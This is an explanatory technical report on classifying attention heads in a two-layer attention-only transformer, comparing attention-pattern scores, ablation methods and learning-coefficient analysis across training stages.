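# Classifying attention heads in two-layer transformers: refined learning coefficients compared with ablation

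## The two-layer model and the patterns it learns

Transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. While the network processes one token, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier ones. Even a small transformer has a dozen or more heads, and after training they do different jobs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, sort heads into types. A previous-token head attends mainly to the token just before the current one, and a current-token head attends mainly to the current token. An induction head helps continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. A multigram head helps predict common sequences such as stock phrases.

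Researchers usually assign these types by studying a head's behaviour, either where it attends or which predictions get worse when it is removed (ablation). A second method instead uses the local learning coefficient, a quantity from statistical theory, to estimate how complex a head's weights are at many points in training, then groups heads whose complexity rises and falls in a similar way. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland et al., 2024) applies both methods to the sixteen heads of one small language model. It reports that they sort the heads the same way, though it also describes several heads that fit their group poorly. Most of the evidence comes from that one model, so how it was built and trained matters for the rest of this report.

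### Next-token prediction and attention heads

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the weights so as to raise the probability of the token that really does come next. The per-token loss at one position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. A probability of one half costs 0.69, and a probability of one hundredth costs 4.61. A model that spread its probability evenly over 5,000 tokens would pay 8.52 at every position. The loss of the whole model, with weights $w$, on $n$ texts of $K$ tokens is the average of these costs:

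$$\ell_n(w) = \frac{1}{n(K-1)}\sum_{i,k} c_{i,k}(w),\qquad c_{i,k}(w) = -\log p_w\left(t^i_{k+1}\mid t^i_1,\dots,t^i_k\right)$$

Here $t^i_k$ is the $k$-th token of the $i$-th text, $c_{i,k}$ is the per-token loss at that position, and the sum runs over all $n$ texts and the first $K-1$ positions of each. A head that matters only for closing brackets changes the loss mainly at a small share of positions, so its effect is hard to see in the average. Researchers studying individual heads therefore often examine the per-token losses.

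In the transformer, each position in the text has its own vector, the residual stream. It starts as the embedding of the token at that position, a vector that the model learns for each entry in its vocabulary. Every attention head computes an update from the stream and adds it to the stream. After the last layer, a final matrix (the unembedding) turns each vector into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Heads are said to "read" from the stream and "write" to it, and both operations are matrix multiplications. Since heads only add to the stream, a head in the second layer can use what a head in the first layer wrote, but heads in the same layer cannot use each other's output.

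The computation in one head has two halves. Write $x_k$ for the residual stream at position $k$ and $p_k$ for a learned vector that encodes the position itself. Leaving out biases and layer normalisation (a rescaling step), the head computes attention weights

$$\alpha_{k,j} = \frac{\exp\left(q_k\cdot \kappa_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{i\le k}\exp\left(q_k\cdot \kappa_i/\sqrt{d}\right)},\qquad q_k = W_Q(x_k+p_k),\quad \kappa_j = W_K(x_j+p_j)$$

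and then adds this vector to the stream at position $k$:

$$W_O\sum_{j\le k}\alpha_{k,j}\,W_V x_j$$

The vector $q_k$ is the query, $\kappa_j$ is the key, and $d$ is their length, which is 32 in this model. The weights $\alpha_{k,j}$ add up to one and cover only the current and earlier positions. The queries and keys determine where the head attends, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies from there into the stream. Two heads can have the same attention pattern but pass on different information, so the pattern alone is incomplete evidence of what a head does for the predictions.

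In this architecture, the position vector enters the queries and keys but not the values $W_V x_j$, a design known as Shortformer-style embedding. This makes it easy for a head to attend by position regardless of the tokens, as previous-token and current-token heads do.

### The model and its training

Wang and colleagues took over a model that Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, had already trained and studied. It has two layers with eight heads each. Head 0:1 is the second head of the first layer and head 1:6 the seventh head of the second layer, with both counts starting at 0. (The figures in Hoogland and colleagues count from 1, so that the same two heads appear there as 1:2 and 2:7.)

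The model has no MLPs, the feed-forward blocks that follow attention in an ordinary transformer. This choice comes from earlier interpretability work, including *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). An induction head needs at least two layers of attention, and without MLPs the path from a head to the prediction is short enough to analyse.

The residual stream is 256 numbers wide, the context (the longest text the model can process at once) is 1,024 tokens, and the vocabulary has 5,000 tokens. The model has 3,355,016 trainable parameters, about three quarters of which are in the embedding and unembedding matrices. Each head has four 256-by-32 matrices, or 32,768 weights, and the sixteen heads together have roughly 16% of the total.

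Hoogland and colleagues cut the tokenizer of GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, from about 50,000 tokens to 5,000, which splits many ordinary words into pieces. For example, "Python" becomes P/y/th/on and "framework" becomes f/ram/ew/ork. A good part of what the two-layer model learns about common sequences is therefore how to finish words that would be single tokens in a normal vocabulary.

Training ran for 50,000 steps on a filtered subset of the Pile, a large public collection of text. Each step used 100 contexts, for about 5 billion tokens in all, and the model saw each text once. Hoogland and colleagues saved the weights every ten steps, and the resulting 5,000 checkpoints let researchers follow a single head through training. Later work has reused the same trained network. For example, *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) takes its list of previous-token, current-token and induction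 heads from the earlier papers, so agreement among these papers on how to classify each head is not independent confirmation.

### Bigrams, n-grams, skip n-grams and brackets

The simplest regularity in text is the bigram, a pair of adjacent tokens such as "mot" followed by "ion". A model can predict bigrams with only the embedding and unembedding, without any attention head. An n-gram is a common run of $n$ adjacent tokens. To finish the four-token n-gram P/y/th/on, the model needs information about the earlier tokens "P" and "y", because "th" has many other continuations. Some attention head must carry that information forward.

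A skip n-gram is a sequence of tokens that are not all adjacent. In "keep … safe", for example, "keep" makes "safe" more likely whether the object between them is short or long. Wang and colleagues use "multigram" for any common sequence of tokens, adjacent or with gaps, and the multigrams in their analysis are mostly three or four tokens long.

Dyck patterns are the skip n-grams in which a later item closes an earlier one, as ")" closes "(". They are named after the Dyck languages of formal language theory, which consist of correctly nested brackets. Wang and colleagues also include quotation marks, Markdown symbols, and pairs such as "neither … nor" and "Why … ?". Nesting makes these patterns harder than other skip n-grams because the model has to keep track of which brackets are still open.

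These are all facts about the training data, and the model has to store them in its weights more or less one by one. Induction patterns follow a general rule instead. If a text contains [A][B] and later [A] again, then [B] is a good guess for the next token, whatever A and B are. This holds even for pairs that never occurred in training. Since a rule takes less information to specify than a long list, we might expect a measure of complexity to separate induction heads from multigram heads.

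### The induction circuit

Olsson and colleagues describe the mechanism as a circuit of two heads in different layers. Their example is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", and for simplicity we assume that each word is one token.

1. At the first "sat", a previous-token head in the first layer attends to "cat". It writes a vector into the residual stream at "sat" which encodes that the preceding token was "cat".
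2. At the second "cat", an induction head in the second layer computes its query from the current token. Its key matrix responds to the vector that the previous-token head wrote, so the key at "sat" matches the query and the head attends to "sat".
3. The value and output matrices of the induction head copy the identity of the attended token into the stream at the second "cat". This raises the score of "sat" as the next token.

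After "sat", the same steps make "on" more likely, then "the", and so on through the sentence. In Hoogland and colleagues' model, heads 0:1 and 0:4 do the first step and heads 1:6 and 1:7 do the other two.

A one-layer model cannot do this, because its key at "sat" can depend only on the token "sat" and its position, not on the "cat" before it. In a two-layer model, the second layer's keys can also depend on the first layer's output. Researchers call this K-composition (K for key).

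Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where memorised phrases don't help. They also link these heads to in-context learning, meaning that a model's loss falls as it gets further into a text. They rate their evidence that induction heads account for most of this effect as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but much weaker for large models. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared twelve language models on a narrower ability, learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. They found that a different kind of head is mainly responsible for this ability, especially in the larger models. This result limits how far the induction-head explanation extends, but it doesn't change the account of the two-layer model.

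### Five stages of training

The model learns these patterns at different points in training. Hoogland and colleagues divide the training run into five stages, LM1 to LM5. They estimated the learning coefficient of the whole model at many checkpoints and placed a boundary wherever this estimate, rather than the loss curve, levelled off. They looked for what had changed within each stage only after setting the boundaries.

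| Stage | Steps (approximate) | Change in test loss | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | Bigrams |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | Common n-grams and the use of position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | No clear new structure; convergence |

About four fifths of the total fall in loss comes in the first two stages, before the induction circuit works. The evidence for LM1 is that the model's predictions come closest to the bigram frequencies of the training data around step 900, when their loss is only 0.3 above the lowest that bigram statistics allow.

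During LM2 the model starts to use position. Hoogland and colleagues found that setting the position vectors to zero made no noticeable difference to the loss before step 900 but increased it afterwards. In this stage the model improves on common sequences of three and four tokens much faster than on ordinary text at the same positions. The heads that later become induction heads also begin to compose with first-layer heads during LM2, thousands of steps before their attention patterns show any induction.

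The labels of LM3 and LM4 are less exact than the table suggests. Attention to the previous token rises a little in LM2, and in the two heads that end up in the circuit it keeps rising through LM3 and LM4. During LM4, the second-layer heads start attending in the induction pattern. The model also gets better at late positions in a text relative to early ones, and it predicts the pieces of a rare name such as D/urs/ley once the name has appeared before. The learning coefficient of the whole model falls only in LM3. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interaction between heads may cause this, but leave the question open.

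Work on other models also supports the broad order of simple statistics first and longer dependencies later. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), attention-only transformers trained on synthetic sequences go through plateaus that match unigram, bigram and trigram prediction. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) also finds that a simplified two-layer transformer with a five-symbol vocabulary learns in stages.

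The exact boundaries are less certain. Hoogland and colleagues found LM1 to LM4 in all five of their training runs, which differed in initial weights and data order, but LM5 split into two further stages in three of the five. Wang and colleagues trained three more models with the same recipe and report that some of the runs have no LM3, meaning that the learning coefficient of the whole model never dips. The estimator's settings may explain part of the difference, since Wang and colleagues suspect they caused smaller shifts in the boundaries of LM3 on other datasets. The heads appeared more consistently than the dip, with each of the additional runs ending with at least one previous-token head and at least one induction head.

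## Head types read from attention patterns

The most direct way to classify a head is to run the model on text and look at where the head attends. Olsson and colleagues made this systematic by scoring how much attention falls on the position that a given type of head should favour. Hoogland and colleagues computed two such scores for the two-layer model throughout its training, and Wang and colleagues used the resulting labels.

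### The previous-token score and the induction score

For the previous-token score, Hoogland and colleagues generated 10,000 random sequences of 16 to 64 tokens, each beginning with a special start token. For every sequence they recorded how much a head attends from the last position to the position just before it, and then averaged. Write $\alpha^{h}_{k,j}(i)$ for the attention weight of head $h$ from position $k$ to position $j$ in sequence $i$, and $K_i$ for the length of that sequence. Then

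$$\mathrm{PT}(h)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha^{h}_{K_i,\,K_i-1}(i),\qquad N=10{,}000$$

A perfect previous-token head scores 1. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores between 1/64 and 1/16, so a score of 0.3 is far above chance.

The induction score, also known as the prefix-matching score, uses 10,000 random sequences of 128 tokens. Each contains a token [A] once in the first half and once in the second half, with a token [B] directly after the first [A]. The other tokens are random, but neither [A] nor [B] occurs among them. If $a_i$ is the position of the first [A] and $a'_i$ the position of the second, the score is

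$$\mathrm{PM}(h)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha^{h}_{a'_i,\,a_i+1}(i)$$

Position $a_i+1$ holds [B], the token an induction head should attend to. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022), a study of a 66-billion-parameter model, gives pseudocode that uses the same position, summing the attention on the token after every earlier copy of the current token.

The appendix of Hoogland and colleagues, however, defines the score using a different cell, the attention from the second [A] back to the first [A] (position $a_i$). A perfect induction head would score zero by this definition, and a head that looks for earlier copies of the current token would score highly. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) has a separate duplicate-token score for such heads. Hoogland and colleagues' wording is probably a slip, because Wang and colleagues later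 checked the same heads with a rule that requires the strongest attention to fall on the first [B], and again classified 1:6 and 1:7 as induction heads. The definition by Olsson and colleagues has a similar problem. Even after a published correction, one sentence describes attending to earlier tokens that "were followed by" the current one, which taken literally means the token before [A]. The next sentence makes clear that they mean the token that induction would predict.

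### A worked example

The table gives invented attention weights for an induction head on a sequence of five tokens: the start token, A, B, C, and A again. Each row is a position the head attends from, and its weights add up to one.

| From \ to | start | A | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1.00 | | | | |
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | | | |
| B | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | | |
| C | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | |
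| A | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last row follows from the softmax formula. Suppose the scaled products of the query at the second A with the five keys are 0.7, 0, 2.7, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are 2.01, 1, 14.88, 1 and 1. These sum to 19.89, and dividing each by the sum gives the row. K-composition with a previous-token head makes the product for B the largest.

The induction score is the attention from the second A to B, which is 0.75. The previous-token score is the attention from the last position to C, which is 0.05. This head therefore counts as an induction head and not as a previous-token head. Hoogland and colleagues' wording describes the attention from the second A to the first, which would also give 0.05.

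Some papers compute the previous-token score differently. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which studies GPT-2 small, averages the attention over all pairs of neighbouring positions. In the example, that gives (0.90 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05)/4 = 0.29, almost six times the value from the last position alone. Most of this score comes from the second row, where the previous token is the start token. Induction heads often attend to the start token when there is nothing to match. In a long sequence, this row has little effect on the average. Hoogland and colleagues avoid the problem because they read only the last position of sequences with at least 16 tokens.

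The start token also affects the results. Olsson and colleagues left it out of one test by mistake, and some heads that did prefix matching on real text then scored anomalously low.

### Which heads the scores pick out

Neither score has a cut-off. Olsson and colleagues describe a continuum in which a clear subset of heads scores far above chance. Hoogland and colleagues plot both scores over training and point to the heads whose curves rise, without setting a threshold or listing final values. Other papers rank the heads. For example, *Interpretability in the Wild* singles out the two heads of GPT-2 small with the highest previous-token score. Some head will rank highest even in a model with no previous-token head, so a visible gap between a few heads and the rest is better evidence.

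The two-layer model has two previous-token heads, 0:1 and 0:4, and two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, which together form the induction circuit. Attention patterns alone were not enough to pick out 0:1 and 0:4, so Hoogland and colleagues used composition scores to determine which first-layer heads belong to the circuit. These scores, computed from the weights, measure how much a second-layer head reads from the directions that a first-layer head writes to.

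Wang and colleagues also give slightly different sources for the induction label. In the main text they cite an earlier paper that detects induction heads from the eigenvalues of weight matrices, but in the appendix they attribute the label to attention scores. This probably makes no difference in a model of this size, because Olsson and colleagues found that the two kinds of measure correlate well in small attention-only models.

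Head 0:5 is the current-token head. Wang and colleagues say that it attends almost entirely to the current token but give no formula for measuring this. The obvious score would be the average of $\alpha^{h}_{k,k}$, the diagonal of the attention matrix, excluding the first position, where the weight is always 1. It is much less clear what 0:5 contributes to the predictions.

Heads 0:1, 0:4 and 0:5 are often called positional heads because their attention depends on relative position and not on which tokens are there. Wang and colleagues don't use this class and instead divide these heads into previous-token and current-token heads. Attention scores determine the type of five of the sixteen heads. The other eleven are multigram heads. No single position in the attention matrix is typical of them, so researchers classify them by what happens when a head is removed.

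### The same attention pattern can have different effects

Both scores leave out the value and output matrices, so they can't distinguish a head that helps a prediction from one that harms it. If we multiply the output matrix $W_O$ of the head in the worked example by −1, all the attention weights stay the same and the induction score is still 0.75, but the head now lowers the logit of B as the next token instead of raising it.

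*Interpretability in the Wild* reports that some heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the correct next token on repeated random sequences.

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties. It attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output raises that token's logit (copying). Across their models, heads with high prefix-matching scores usually copy as well, but there are exceptions. In a model with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, a head that helps with translation scores 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. The researchers suggest that later layers process its output further. Another head, which copies text literally, scores 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying.

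*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) still uses separate tests for prefix matching and copying. It tests whether ten heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that carry a user's opinion are simply induction heads. Both tests use repeated random tokens, and the threshold for each is the score of the tenth-ranked head. None of the ten opinion-carrying heads passes both tests, and all ten are at chance level on copying.

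Prefix-matching attention can also appear without any training that rewards copying. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) took the output of a layer with previous-token heads from a partly trained model and inserted it into a model with random weights. The highest prefix-matching score among the later, untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Some of these heads were also among the top prefix-matching heads at the end of normal training, so part of a head's score may come from its random starting weights. The effect is too small to explain a score of several tenths.

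Hoogland and colleagues scored the heads of the two-layer model only on prefix matching. The scores therefore show that 1:6 and 1:7 meet one part of the two-part definition, and the evidence that they copy has to come from elsewhere, mainly from ablation. Attending to a token and copying it are probably more closely linked here than in the 40-layer model, because both heads are in the last layer and, without MLPs, no later component can transform their output before the unembedding.

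### Testing the induction story with causal scrubbing

A label may describe only part of how a head works, even when the head attends as the label predicts. A causal-scrubbing study measured how large that part is for induction heads in another two-layer attention-only model, which has eight heads per layer and the same Shortformer-style positions. Head numbers are arbitrary in each trained network, so head 1.6 in that study does not correspond to head 1:6 in Wang and colleagues' model.

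Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about which inputs to a computation matter. Researchers keep those inputs and replace all the others with values from an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should predict about as well as before.

The study first picked out two induction heads and one previous-token head by inspecting attention patterns. It then measured the loss at positions where induction was likely to help, namely where the current token came from a list of tokens for which a simple induction rule beats bigram statistics. With the induction heads running on an unrelated text, the loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213. The researchers expressed every later result as the share of this gap of 0.053 that a hypothesis recovers:

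$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{0.213-\text{loss under the hypothesis}}{0.053}$$

They started with the strictest version of the standard induction circuit, in which the keys come only from the previous-token head and the queries and values come only from token embeddings. They tested each claim separately, then all three together, and revised the hypothesis several times.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All at once |
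|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard mechanism | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 2. All first-layer heads matter, but the way their attention varies with the text does not | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 3. As 2, with queries and keys built from the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 4. As 3, with the previous-token head and three "self-attending" heads left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 5. As 3, with the three self-attending heads treated as always attending to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
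| 6. As 5, with a rule for the exceptions of the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The standard mechanism recovers only about a third of the gap. This doesn't make the induction label wrong, because the two heads clearly help at these positions and attend to the token after the earlier copy, but the mechanism doesn't fully explain how they find that token. The second hypothesis does better because first-layer heads often attend to the current position, which changes each token's vector in a predictable way that the induction heads can learn to use. The third allows matching on more than one token, so an earlier "X A" followed by B is a stronger cue than "A" alone. The fourth recovers the most, but it is less specific than the second and third about what the first-layer heads do.

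A replication that Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research contributed to the paper by Olsson and colleagues supports this. He replaced heads' attention patterns in two-layer models with idealised ones and measured how much of the performance lost by removing each head this recovered. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% for the previous-token head. For the induction head, attention to the start token and to exact one-token matches recovered about 65%, and allowing two-token matches added another 10%.

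The first-layer heads in the scrubbing study also did more than their labels describe. The previous-token head skipped the apostrophe in "I've", so that "ve" attended to "I". After "a" or "an" it often attended two tokens back, and on full stops it attended to the current token more than usual. Its attention depended on content as well as position, although a score computed from random tokens would average out most of the effect of content.

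The self-attending heads are a more serious problem for the idea of a positional head. Averaged over many texts, they attend mostly to the current token, as a current-token head would. But on a given text, at least one of them spreads its attention over all the earlier copies of that token, so it matches by content. Random sequences would hide this difference because, with 5,000 possible tokens and at most 64 positions, the last token has an earlier copy only about 1% of the time. Researchers would have to measure the attention of head 0:5 in Wang and colleagues' model on text with repeated tokens to find out whether it is positional or matches by content.

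## Head types found by ablation

Attention scores leave eleven heads unclassified and don't show whether heads 1:6 and 1:7 copy the tokens they attend to. To address both gaps, Wang and colleagues removed each head in turn and looked at which predictions got worse. There are several ways to remove a head, and the choice affects the result.

### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Ablation leaves the weights alone and overwrites the output of one head while the model runs. Write $z_{i,k}$ for the vector that the head would add to the residual stream at position $k$ of text $i$. The researcher substitutes another vector $\tilde z_{i,k}$ and lets the rest of the computation go on as usual. Wang and colleagues compared three substitutes:

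$$\text{zero: }\ \tilde z_{i,k}=0\qquad\quad \text{mean: }\ \tilde z_{i,k}=\mu\qquad\quad \text{resampling: }\ \tilde z_{i,k}=z_{i',k}\ \ (i'\neq i)$$

Here $\mu$ is the head's average output over a dataset and $i'$ is another text. For resampling, they ran 25 texts at a time and replaced the head's output on each text with its output on the neighbouring text in the batch.

The ablation score of head $h$ is the rise in loss that follows:

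$$A(h)=\frac{1}{n(K-1)}\sum_{i,k}\Delta_{i,k}(h),\qquad \Delta_{i,k}(h)=c^{\,\text{ablated}}_{i,k}(w)-c_{i,k}(w)$$

As before, $c_{i,k}$ is the per-token loss. A score of zero means the head makes no difference on average, and a negative score means the model predicts better without it.

An invented example shows how far the three methods can differ. Suppose the next token is always X or Y, and the head outputs 5 when X is right and 1 when Y is right. The model's score for X minus its score for Y equals the head's output minus 3, where the −3 comes from the rest of the model and is the same for every text. The difference is then +2 when X is right and −2 when Y is right, so the intact model always gives the right token a probability of 0.88, for a loss of 0.127.

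| Text | Right token | Head's output | Loss, intact | Loss, zero | Loss, mean | Loss, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 5 | 0.127 | 3.049 | 0.693 | 2.127 (output 1, from text 4) |
| 2 | X | 5 | 0.127 | 3.049 | 0.693 | 0.127 (output 5, from text 1) |
| 3 | Y | 1 | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.693 | 2.127 (output 5, from text 2) |
| 4 | Y | 1 | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.693 | 0.127 (output 1, from text 3) |
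| Average | | | 0.127 | 1.549 | 0.693 | 1.127 |
| Ablation score | | | | 1.422 | 0.566 | 1.000 |

With mean ablation, the head outputs 3 on every text and the model gives X and Y a probability of one half each. This is the best possible prediction for a model that can't tell the two kinds of text apart, so the score of 0.566 measures the value of the information in the head's output.

Resampling gives texts 1 and 3 an output from a text of the other kind, so the model favours the wrong token, and the score of 1.000 includes the effect of this wrong information. The score also depends on the order of the batch. If the texts had alternated between X and Y, every text would have received the wrong output and the score would have been 2.000. Averaging over many texts removes this dependence on order.

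Zero ablation has the highest score because it also removes the head's average output of 3, which the −3 in the rest of the model normally cancels. The model then scores every text as a strong case of Y, which improves its predictions on texts 3 and 4 but makes those on texts 1 and 2 much worse.

### What each method assumes

Zero ablation treats an output of zero as neutral, but nothing in training makes it so. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026) therefore describes zero as an arbitrary value and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation. Any output can be written as its mean plus a deviation, $z=\mu+(z-\mu)$. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, points out that zero ablation removes both parts while mean ablation removes only the deviation. It still uses zero ablation, because the versions of mean ablation it tried barely distinguished between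 groups of heads. It treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the head's complete output.

Mean ablation assumes that a head's average output represents "no information". *Circuit Breaking* (2023) argues that the mean is the most general estimate of a value withheld from the rest of the network. The dataset therefore determines what counts as information. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean and resampling ablation delete only what varies across the dataset. A head with the same output on every text would score zero, however much the model relied on it.

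The mean can also be a value that the head never produces, such as 3 in the example, where the head outputs only 1 or 5. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) reports that the activations of individual neurons often have a prominent peak, and proposes substituting the most common value. Another option, from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), is the constant that gives the lowest loss. In the example, that constant is also 3, because the two kinds of text are symmetric.

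Resampling replaces a head's output with one that the head produced on a different text, so it avoids made-up values. For this reason *The Hydra Effect* (2023) considers it probably the most principled of the common methods. But the model then runs on a combination of one text's residual stream and another text's head output that would not normally occur.

For a second-layer head, mean ablation should do no more damage than resampling, averaged over many texts. Apart from the final layer normalisation, the model's scores for the next token depend linearly on the head's output, and the loss is a convex function of those scores, so the loss at the average output can't exceed the average loss over all outputs. First-layer heads have no such guarantee because their output passes through the attention of the second layer. Zero ablation can do more or less damage than either method. *On the importance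 of single directions for generalization* (2018) found it significantly less damaging than mean ablation in image-recognition networks, the opposite of the example above. One possible reason is that many units in such networks are usually inactive, so zero is close to their typical value.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* computes the mean separately for each position in the text and doesn't ablate the first position, since the output there is the same for every text. Wang and colleagues describe their substitute only as the mean across the dataset. In their model, computing the mean separately for each position probably makes little difference beyond the first few positions, because the position vectors don't enter a head's values.

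### Running the model outside its training conditions

During training, all sixteen heads ran on every text and the second-layer weights adapted to the first layer's outputs, so the model was not optimized to predict well with a head missing. (Networks trained with layer dropout, which skips parts of the network at random, are an exception, as *The Hydra Effect* notes.) An ablated model can therefore fail because it lacks the head's information, but also because the remaining components receive inputs unlike any they had in training, which has nothing to do with what the head does.

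Ablating a head that is irrelevant to the task can still disrupt later components, because they all read from the same residual stream. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason zero ablation is more aggressive than mean ablation. In its experiments, a reduced model needed more components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention, not only ablation, push a network into internal states that it doesn't normally reach. This can be harmless, but it can also activate pathways that play no part in normal operation, which makes the experiment a misleading guide to how the network works.

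In the two-layer model, the problem is more serious for first-layer heads. Each one's output enters the queries, keys and values of all eight second-layer heads, whereas no other head receives the output of a second-layer head. The softmax can turn a modest change in a key into a large change in attention. The ablation score of a first-layer head therefore combines its direct effect on the prediction with the disruption that ablating it causes in the second layer.

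Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, note that the field has no principled way to tell when such shifts invalidate a result. They also describe a problem that can occur without unusual inputs. If two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect, so both look unimportant. This could lower the scores of the two previous-token heads and the two induction heads. In some models, other components also compensate for a removed head, so a low score doesn't prove that the head did nothing.

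Wang and colleagues ran all three methods on all sixteen heads and found that each head's score changed over training in mostly the same way under each method. Resampling separated the types most clearly, but the researchers used mean ablation for their other experiments, including classifying the heads, because the practical differences were small.

### From ablation to a label

An ablation score measures how much a head matters, but not what it does. Kadem and Zheng point out that one head can do several unrelated jobs depending on the text, and a single score combines them. Wang and colleagues therefore looked at where the per-token increases $\Delta_{i,k}$ are largest. Their procedure for each head has five steps.

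1. Mean-ablate the head and compute the rise in loss at every position in 100,000 samples from the training data.
2. Keep the 1,000 tokens in context with the largest rise. A token in context is one position in one text.
3. For each of them, record the current token, the next token, and the token to which the head attends most.
4. Test whether the token in context fits an induction pattern, a Dyck pattern, a skip n-gram or an n-gram, in that order. The first pattern that fits "explains" the token in context, and the later tests don't apply.
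5. Label the head by the pattern that explains the largest share of the 1,000, then inspect the explained and unexplained cases by hand.

The second step selects very few positions. If each sample is a full context of 1,024 tokens, the 1,000 come from about 102 million positions, or roughly one in 100,000. Even if the loss rose by 10 at each of them, they would add only about 0.0001 to the head's ablation score. The score averages over all positions and the label describes only the most extreme cases, so they depend on almost entirely different parts of the data. The procedure also keeps only increases in loss. This excludes the positions where ablation improves the prediction, which is where a head that mainly lowers the probability of certain tokens would show up.

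The four tests differ in how much they use the head's attention.

| Order | Pattern | When a token in context passes | Uses the most-attended token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Induction | The next token repeats what followed an earlier copy of the current token, and the head attends most to the position expected of its type (for an induction head, the earlier copy of the next token) | Yes |
| 2 | Dyck | The next token closes an earlier opening item, and everything between the two is correctly nested | No |
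| 3 | Skip n-gram | The tokens match an entry in a prepared list, such as "keep … safe" or the full stops in "N.A.S.A." | Not specified |
| 4 | n-gram | The sequence from the most-attended token up to and including the next token occurs in at least two tokens in context | Yes |

As Wang and colleagues describe it, the first test requires a head's strongest attention to be on the second [A] when the model is about to predict the second [B]. This seems wrong for previous-token heads, because the second [A] is the current token at that point, so a previous-token head would attend to the token before it. The description fits a current-token head instead. Since the two previous-token heads often pass the test, the code probably counts positions differently from the text.

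The third test is partly circular. Wang and colleagues compiled its list of phrasal verbs by reading tokens in context, so the list is bound to fit some of the data it helps to classify. They expect the list to miss quite a few other skip n-grams. The fourth test sets no minimum for the attention weight or the length of the sequence, so a head that attends to the current token can meet it with any pair of adjacent tokens that occurs twice. The test is harder to meet for a head that attends far back, because the long sequence it produces is unlikely to occur twice.

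### Two tokens in context

The two texts here and their probabilities are invented. In the first, the model has read P/y/th and should predict "on". The intact model gives "on" a probability of 0.60. Mean-ablating head 0:3 lowers this to 0.05 and raises the per-token loss by about 2.5, which we assume is among the 1,000 largest rises for 0:3. The head attends most to "P".

The induction test fails because "th" hasn't occurred earlier in the text. The Dyck test fails because "on" doesn't close anything, and the list of skip n-grams has no matching entry. For the n-gram test, we take the sequence from "P" to the next token, P/y/th/on. If the same sequence appears in another token in context, this one counts as an n-gram. If "Python" occurs only once among them, this one remains unexplained, although the head does the same thing in both cases.

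The second text is the code "f(x) + f(x)", with one token per symbol. The model should predict the last ")" after reading up to the second "x". Mean-ablating the induction head 1:6 lowers the probability of ")" from 0.90 to 0.02, which raises the loss by about 3.8. The head attends most to the first ")", the token that followed the earlier "x".

This prediction passes the induction test, so the procedure stops there. It would also pass the Dyck test, which ignores attention, because ")" closes the "(" before it, so it counts as induction only because the induction test comes first. If we ablate head 1:5 instead, and that head attends most to the opening "(", the induction test fails and the same prediction counts as a Dyck pattern.

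### The sixteen labels

The table gives each head's type at the end of training and the kinds of text for which Wang and colleagues found it most important.

| Head | Type | Sub-speciality |
|---|---|---|
| 0:0 | Multigram | n-grams, especially prepositional phrases ("Chamber of Commerce") |
| 0:1 | Previous-token | Proper nouns |
| 0:2 | Multigram | n-grams; tokens that follow a closing parenthesis |
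| 0:3 | Multigram | n-grams |
| 0:4 | Previous-token | Dates; multiple spaces |
| 0:5 | Current-token | None identified |
| 0:6 | Multigram | n-grams; tokens that follow a closing quotation mark |
| 0:7 | Multigram (Dyck) | Brackets, including nested ones; double spaces and sentence starts |
| 1:0 | Multigram | n-grams, especially numbers and prices, hyphenated phrases ("first-ever"), and time spans ending in "ago" |
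| 1:1 | Multigram | n-grams, especially proper nouns; double spaces; the end of "than" in comparisons |
| 1:2 | Multigram | n-grams, especially dates and sentence starts |
| 1:3 | Multigram (Dyck) | Split constructions ("neither … nor", "Why … ?", "most … ever"); abbreviations |
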